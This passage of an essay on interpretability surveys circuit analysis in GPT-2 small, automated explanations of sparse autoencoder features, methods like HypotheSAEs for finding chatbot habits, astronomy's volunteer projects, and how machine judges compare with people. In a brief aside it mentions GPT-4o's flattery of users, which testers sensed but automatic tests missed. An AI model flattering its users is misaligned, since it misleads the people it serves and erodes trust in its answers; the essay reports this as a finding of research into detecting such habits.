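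A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and two other heads that make the correct name less likely, was at least as faithful as the full one but failed the completeness test much more easily. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the full circuit.

The circuit also led researchers to a counterexample. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the model made this mistake 0.4 percent of the time, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and a patient volunteer might have done so by looking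 for cases where the rule should fail.

### How far a circuit explains a model

García-Carrasco and colleagues used similar methods on the acronym rule. In prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", they separately changed the word that supplies the next letter, the earlier words, and the letters already written. They found that eight heads together do the task about as well as the whole model, even with every other head held at its average output. Four of these, the letter mover heads, copy the capital letter from the right word. One is especially important for the third letter. Adding it alone raised the correct letter's score from about one unit below that of the highest-scoring wrong letter to about two units above.

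The researchers also replaced the nouns with random strings of letters and reported the same results, so the circuit probably doesn't depend on particular words. Their main test was for faithfulness, which is whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's behavior, so the eight heads may have backups that the researchers didn't identify.

Both circuits include head 9.9, which copies names in one task and letters in the other. "Name mover" is accurate for the sentences about John and Mary, but too narrow to cover everything the head does. Experts who have intervened inside a model can therefore describe a pattern too narrowly, just as a volunteer who reads ten snippets from Quora can.

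A circuit also explains only the model where researchers found it. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, in which some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name. Even in GPT-2 small, the explanation leaves out the layers between the attention heads, but the model can't do the task if all of those layers except the first are switched off.

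Researchers also disagree about what some interventions prove. An edit can change the output by pushing the model into a state it would never reach on its own. In 2023, Makelov and coauthors argued that methods that swap only part of the activations at one place in a model can create interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even good explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. They attributed the examples of illusions to how Makelov and coauthors had trained and evaluated the methods, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

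Recent work still uses the name circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses it to study why the model gets some sentences wrong. The original circuit was built to explain correct answers and doesn't fully explain these errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which examines language models that run interpretability experiments on their own, reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit. The description gets the main groups of heads right and refers to published work and tutorials, but it credits the circuit to Anthropic rather than to Redwood and its coauthors. GPT-5 had apparently memorized the result. A program that seems to rediscover a famous circuit may also have memorized it, so a fairer test would use an unpublished pattern.

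### Sharing out the work

Programs can do most of the repetitive work, such as running a prompt 20 times, putting 200 names into a template, holding the date fixed and counting the answers. A person still has to decide what counts as a success, as the two scores for GPT-2 small show.

Participants can supply test cases. PatchLens users struggled to plan experiments with many prompts, but they could fill in a form with one new case that should fit the rule and one that shouldn't. These should come from someone who has read the rule but not the original examples. Otherwise the test cases may share whatever was odd about the examples, and the second test won't be independent of the first.

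Experts would still have to do the interventions, which involve choices that a beginner wouldn't know to make. In the work on names, setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, because later parts of the model may depend on the head's usual level of activation. Replacing the output with its average over the original sentences would have kept some of the information the researchers wanted to remove, such as the fact that a name was repeated, so they used the average over sentences with three different names.

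An expert can't test a reported pattern if the report leaves out what the participant did. Professional researchers leave out details too. Zahran and colleagues looked at 16 published papers that used a model whose system prompt automatically includes a date. Thirteen named the graphics processor and ten described how the software picked tokens, but none gave the date. None of the eleven evaluation programs they examined fixed the date by default.

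For the soup, a report that someone else could check might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The full name shown in the app or programming interface | The company may have replaced the model |
| Date | 21 September 2026, 3 pm | A silent update or a new date in the system prompt may explain a different result |
| Exact prompt | "Give me a recipe for leek soup", as the first message in a new conversation | An earlier message about lemons may have caused the answer |
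| Settings | Default temperature, web search and memory off, no personal instructions | The model may have copied a web page or remembered the user's tastes |
| Number of tries | 20 | One answer looks the same as a habit |
| Failures | 6 recipes without lemon, with their full text | The rate will look like 100 percent |

A website could fill in most of these rows automatically. Redwood's web app did part of this in 2022 with links that reopened the exact prompt. Participants may leave out failures, but a site that runs the 20 tries itself can save every result.

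## What automated methods leave for people to do

The program that reruns a volunteer's prompt 20 times could also use a language model to find what the answers have in common. Language models already explain features in a similar way, in quantities that no group of volunteers could match. In March 2025, Lin counted more than 50 million explanations on Neuronpedia, for features and similar units from 11 models. If 10,000 volunteers each gave an hour a week, they would need more than a year and a half to spend one minute on each explanation, and by then researchers would have newer models to explain.

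In 2023 people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, but stronger models are now used. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a page of recent explanations made with a modified version of OpenAI's method, includes some by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Many are quite specific. Gemini described one feature as responding to words that begin with "Bro", and GPT-5 described another as responding to things tucked behind or between other things.

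Some automated explanations still need checking. GPT-5-mini explained one feature as percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5 explained it as fixed-rate securities and calculations of their price. The snippet on the page, about a "% stock", fits both. A chocolate label that says "70% cocoa" would help to distinguish the two explanations, since only the first predicts that the feature would activate on it at all.

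Flaws in machine-written explanations don't automatically create work for volunteers. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, 2025) describes a new test that exposes biases in existing methods, and proposes to correct them with another program, which revises each explanation repeatedly.

### How a program finds a pattern in text

Programs can also look for patterns in what models write. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots to the same questions. One program converts each answer into a list of properties, such as "contains an apology" or "ends with a question". A second program finds the properties that differ most in frequency between the chatbots. A language model then describes these differences in words, and a final step checks the descriptions on answers that weren't used in the search.

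Without that final step, a search through tens of thousands of properties would turn up many differences that were due to chance.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called HypotheSAEs. It looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The outcome could also be which of two chatbots wrote the text.

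HypotheSAEs starts from embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers representing the meaning of a whole text. An SAE splits the embeddings into roughly a thousand features. A regression then predicts the outcome from these features, with a penalty for each one it uses, which the researchers raise until only 20 remain. For each of the 20, GPT-4o describes what distinguishes ten texts that activate the feature strongly from ten that activate it weakly. It makes three attempts, and the method keeps the description that works best on 200 sample texts.

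The method relies on a feature's description predicting the outcome nearly as well as the feature does, and Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much can be lost. They define the separation of a property as the difference in average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't. If headlines that mention surprise beat a rival headline 60 percent of the time and other headlines do so 45 percent of the time, the separation is 0.15. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the separation of the description differs from that of the feature by at most

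δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the smaller of recall (the share of activating texts that fit the description) and precision (the share of fitting texts that activate the feature). The number q is the smaller of the share of texts that don't fit the description and the share that don't activate the feature.

Suppose a feature is active on 10 percent of headlines and has a separation of 0.20. If the description's recall and precision are both 90 percent, then q is 0.9 and δ is about 0.11, so the description must have a separation of at least 0.09. If the description is so broad that only half the headlines it fits activate the feature, δ is at least 0.5 and the formula gives no guarantee. Overly broad labels are therefore a problem for this method, as they were for people labelling neurons.

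Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp and speeches in the US Congress. HypotheSAEs generated 20 hypotheses for each collection, and GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each one. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 significantly predicted the outcome, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other automatic methods. For example, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. HypotheSAEs analysed the speeches in 18 minutes at a cost of $1.29. One of the other methods took 15 hours and cost about $70, even though it used fewer speeches.

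The 20 hypotheses left much of why people click unexplained. Together, they scored 0.69 at predicting which of two headlines would get more clicks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The comparison with people is indirect. In one trial, the method tried to rediscover five categories that Wikipedia's editors had assigned to articles. It recovered two exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed "a New York State Route" where the editors' category covered roads across the northeastern United States. An earlier study of the Upworthy headlines had people validate its five hypotheses, which scored 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the score to 0.70. But no person checked GPT-4o-mini's marks on the held-out headlines, so any errors in them could have affected the results.

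Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the answers of different chatbots. They ran each answer through Llama 3.3 70B, used only to process the text, and recorded which of 61,521 labelled sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active anywhere in it. For each feature, they measured how often it appeared in one chatbot's answers and subtracted the highest frequency it reached in any other chatbot's answers. A language model rewrote the labels of the top 200 features, and another model summarised them as at most ten differences. A judge model then checked every answer for each difference.

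Without being told to look for it, a program found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than nine other recent models on 1,000 prompts. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton whose final question was how many eggs had left "the basket". Grok-4's response included a request for more context and a note that the riddle had not mentioned a basket.

Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy on collections whose real differences they knew. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the right answer, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tone of voice. Having a language model read the answers directly and propose differences cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average.

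These figures again come from machine judges. In the comparison of chatbots, the judge checked the differences against the same answers the SAE had found them in, so a habit that appeared only on those 1,000 prompts would still have passed the check.

Jiang and colleagues used new prompts to follow up one of their strangest findings. In 10,000 examples from the training data of a model called Tulu-3, the SAE features for mathematics and lists in a question tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The researchers read some of the examples and saw that this was because many answers to mathematics problems included "I hope it is correct". They then tried Tulu-3 on new questions and found that it had learned the phrase. Problems that had several parts and a named character could trigger it even when they were about programming. The researchers had also asked a language model to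 look for odd correlations in the same data, but it missed this one. People still had to make sense of the link between mathematics and hope, but a few researchers did so by reading a small number of examples, without the help of a crowd.

### What happened to astronomy's volunteers

Astronomers have had longer to learn what volunteers can still contribute once machines can do the sorting. The most direct comparison is *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-5-mini the same task as more than 1,650 volunteers. The volunteers had examined sets of plots for 46,334 possible dwarf galaxies near the Milky Way and voted on whether each was a real candidate or junk, with 25 votes per set. GPT-5-mini received similar written instructions, with no example pictures or special training.

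The model did well on the clear cases, where over 85 percent or under 15 percent of the volunteers had voted for a dwarf. The volunteers agreed with 95 percent of its "dwarf" labels, and it found 89 percent of the objects they had called dwarfs. It also identified 55 of the 57 already known dwarf galaxies in the set.

The model was much less useful for deciding what to look at next. It labelled 12,599 of the 43,677 new candidates as dwarfs, far too many to study individually. Volunteers' votes can rank such a list, because an object with 24 votes out of 25 is more likely to be a dwarf than one with 14. The model's stated confidence was high for only 135. The researchers also ran it ten times on each of 4,000 candidates, hoping that the number of "dwarf" answers would work like a vote count. But objects with the same number of "dwarf" answers ranged from very few volunteer votes to very many.

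The study treats the volunteers' votes as the right answers, so it can't show who was right when the model disagreed with them. GPT-5-mini is a small model that the researchers chose partly for its price, and a stronger one might rank the candidates better. The result supports using a small model to discard obvious junk.

Volunteers who sort candidates answer a fixed question, but a volunteer found the Voorwerp by asking a question that was not on the form. The project Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful tried to make noticing unusual things the main task. In *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes*, Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024) trained a program to reproduce pictures of galaxies and gave each of 1.5 million pictures an anomaly score, with higher scores for pictures the program reproduced less well. They mixed the roughly 15,000 highest-scoring pictures with about 185,000 chosen at random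 from the rest. About 2,000 volunteers saw the pictures in grids of 16 and clicked on any galaxy they found particularly interesting.

The anomaly score had no appreciable correlation with how often volunteers chose a picture, although one of its two components tended to be higher for pictures that most volunteers chose. The scores and the volunteers' choices differed most clearly on faulty pictures. Experts checked random samples from one group of high-scoring pictures that volunteers had mostly ignored, and found that over 95 percent were coloured streaks, patches of noise and similar defects. These pictures scored high because they were unusual, but they were of no use to astronomers.

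Popularity among volunteers was also a poor guide to scientific interest. Volunteers often chose merging galaxies and rings, which are easy to notice. Fewer chose gravitational lenses, which are rarer and scientifically more interesting. In a lens, a galaxy's mass bends the light from an object behind it into an arc. A single volunteer tagged six pictures as possible white dwarfs, and a volunteer found that one of these was a white dwarf already listed in a catalogue. A majority vote would have discarded such finds. Giving double weight to the votes of people with Galaxy Zoo experience moved some of the lenses up the list.

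Mantha and colleagues then trained a program to predict which pictures volunteers would choose. When set to find pictures that more than half of the volunteers had chosen, it removed about 80 percent of all the pictures but kept only about 20 percent of the ones it was meant to find. The Vera Rubin Observatory will photograph 20 billion galaxies. Even an 80 percent cut would leave 4 billion, so volunteers will never see most of them.

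Programs can also find things outside the fixed questions. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, trained SAEs on two networks that had processed pictures from the Euclid space telescope. One of them, Zoobot, had learned from volunteers' classifications. Its SAE features included dust lanes in galaxies seen edge-on and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions, neither of which the volunteers' questions had covered. Astronomers have long known about dust lanes, so finding them revealed more about the questionnaire than about galaxies. Some other features remained hard to interpret.

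The second network was trained without labels, by filling in pictures that had 90 percent of their area hidden. Its most frequently active features mainly responded to defects such as saturated stars, much like the anomaly score in Weird & Wonderful. Training on human labels had apparently made Zoobot's features respond more to what astronomers care about. That training required volunteers to classify about a million galaxies in pictures from four other telescopes, then another 170,000 in pictures from Euclid.

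### Noticing what nobody thought to ask

For language models, the closest case to the Voorwerp is GPT-4o's flattery, which some testers sensed vaguely but the automatic tests missed. Those tests looked for problems OpenAI had already thought of, whereas the newer methods don't need anyone to name the problem first. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are best suited to discovering unknown concepts, and that other methods often work just as well for concepts researchers already know. It cites work in which researchers used SAE features to find that people rating chatbots' answers sometimes preferred toxic ones.

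Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that personalised offers of further help began appearing at the end of answers with GPT-4.1 and continued in later models. Many users could have reported this, but the program detected it without them.

People still decide what the program compares. If a model gives worse medical advice to people who make spelling mistakes, a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other models won't reveal it. Someone has to suspect that spelling matters, or at least collect questions with and without mistakes. An SAE can also find only the differences it has features for. The one Jiang and colleagues used has room for 65,536 features, but about 4,000 had no description, possibly because the company that made it had removed many harmful ones. If a model's habit corresponded to one of those, it might never reach the final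 list.

These limits may be temporary. A language model could suggest a thousand comparisons overnight, including one about spelling, and a researcher could train an SAE with more features. To find out whether people add anything, researchers could train a model with several hidden habits, give its outputs to a group of users and to an automatic method, and count the habits that only the users found. None of these studies ran that comparison. If the users found no additional habits over several such trials, the case for recruiting them to look for patterns would be very weak.

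### Knowing a language, a trade or a community

Outside knowledge can help explain the patterns that automated methods find. For example, HypotheSAEs found that speeches containing "I ask unanimous consent" were more likely to come from Republicans. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both houses, and the phrase is a routine part of running the business of Congress. A clerk who had worked there would immediately see that the pattern is probably about which party was in charge, and that it might reverse after an election.

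*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that researchers can specify background conditions before the program selects its features, but they have to know which conditions matter.

The same kind of knowledge could help with chatbots. A nurse might notice that a model gives correct advice on changing a dressing but lists the steps in an order no ward uses. A Tamil speaker might find its polite phrases in Tamil oddly formal. Programs may also be weaker in areas their training data covered poorly. Jiang and colleagues' SAE, for example, was better at finding texts with a given property among chatbot conversations, which resembled its training data, than among other kinds of text.

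This argument rests on a few examples, since none of these studies measured whether nurses or Tamil speakers find patterns that a program misses. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about Congress and nursing, so a strong one might well have correctly explained why Republicans used that phrase more. The role would disappear if models could find and explain such patterns as well as people with the relevant background, in a test where those people didn't know which findings came from a model.

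Running that test would require Tamil speakers, and some questions are about the speakers themselves. For example, whether a phrase insults a community depends on how its members take it. A model can predict their reaction, but only they can confirm the prediction. A project would need perhaps 50 people from the community, who might reasonably expect to be paid.

### Judging explanations from outside

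Players of the Neuronpedia game distrusted GPT-4 as a judge, and researchers have checked such judges against people in several recent studies. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measured how accurately a person and several language models did an odd-one-out task for each of 56 features. The person's accuracy correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.84, so mostly the same features were easy or hard for both. In a smaller test, two people's scores correlated at 0.87.

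For *C2R* (2026), three people with a high-school level of English predicted when 30 features would be active. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 97.3 percent of the time, although the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. This shows that the task suits people without specialist training, and that a cheap model can do it for them. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that its machine judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, in a test its researchers call limited in scale.

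Machine judges are less reliable when the criterion is vague. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of why computer programs fail, machine judges found about 90 percent of the explanations brief enough, while people found 58 percent brief enough. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between people's and machines' rankings of models, but the p-value of 0.28 implies that only about five models were ranked, which is too few to tell whether the rankings agree.

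People don't always agree on vague criteria. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested programs that explain circuits. Its machine judges agreed well with people about the final descriptions, with a kappa of 0.75. The human judges agreed less with each other about whether a program's plan for testing its explanation was sound, and the researchers dropped that measure from their main results.

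So the case for human judges now rests on their independence rather than on greater accuracy, because a machine judge may share the explainer's mistakes. If such mistakes are rare, a machine judge could share them and still agree closely with people on average. In the odd-one-out study, the larger models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and at 0.77 to 0.84 with the person's. This might mean that the models share some blind spots. But the person did only 10 to 20 trials per feature while the models did 100, and the extra noise in the person's scores would lower their correlations with the models' scores anyway.

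Even if there are 50 million explanations, volunteers can estimate the share that are wrong by checking a random sample, because the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on the sample's size. Checking 400 explanations would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. At nine minutes each, the figure from the study of image neurons that used Mechanical Turk, this would take 60 hours. Volunteers could also concentrate on explanations about which two machine judges disagree, though they would then miss mistakes that both judges make.

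A researcher could get some independence more easily by using a judge from another company, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A better test would use networks whose features the researchers had built, so that they knew the right explanations. If machine judges caught the explainer's errors in this test, including those typical of language models, as often as people did, there would be little reason to keep people for this job.

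### The view that none of these roles will last

A sceptic can point out that programs have already taken over several of these jobs. By 2026, researchers were treating programs' agreement with human judgments as a reason to stop using people. Programs now find some model habits that nobody asked about, and each limit described above is an obvious next target for someone who wants to automate more of the work. A model that can read every conversation also has a large advantage over a user who sees only a few.

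The case for automation is persuasive for facts about the model, such as which words activate a feature or how often an answer contains a phrase, because a better program can always do more of that work. It is weaker for facts about people, such as whether constant praise makes them uneasy after a week. Models may become very good at predicting these reactions, but the reactions change. Some readers, for example, became irritated by "delve" only after they had seen it too often. The predictions would therefore still need occasional checks.

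Those checks might need only a few hundred paid participants a year, which would be closer to market research than to Galaxy Zoo. A larger public role would have to come from the other meaning of citizen science, Irwin's idea that people should have a say in scientific decisions. If a program lists 500 habits of a chatbot, someone has to decide which are harmful, which are annoying and which to leave alone. The students and staff in the bias competition did some of this when they included cases that an expert might not have called bias. People can help make that decision even if a machine is better at finding patterns, but no study has yet shown that their involvement improves interpretability research.
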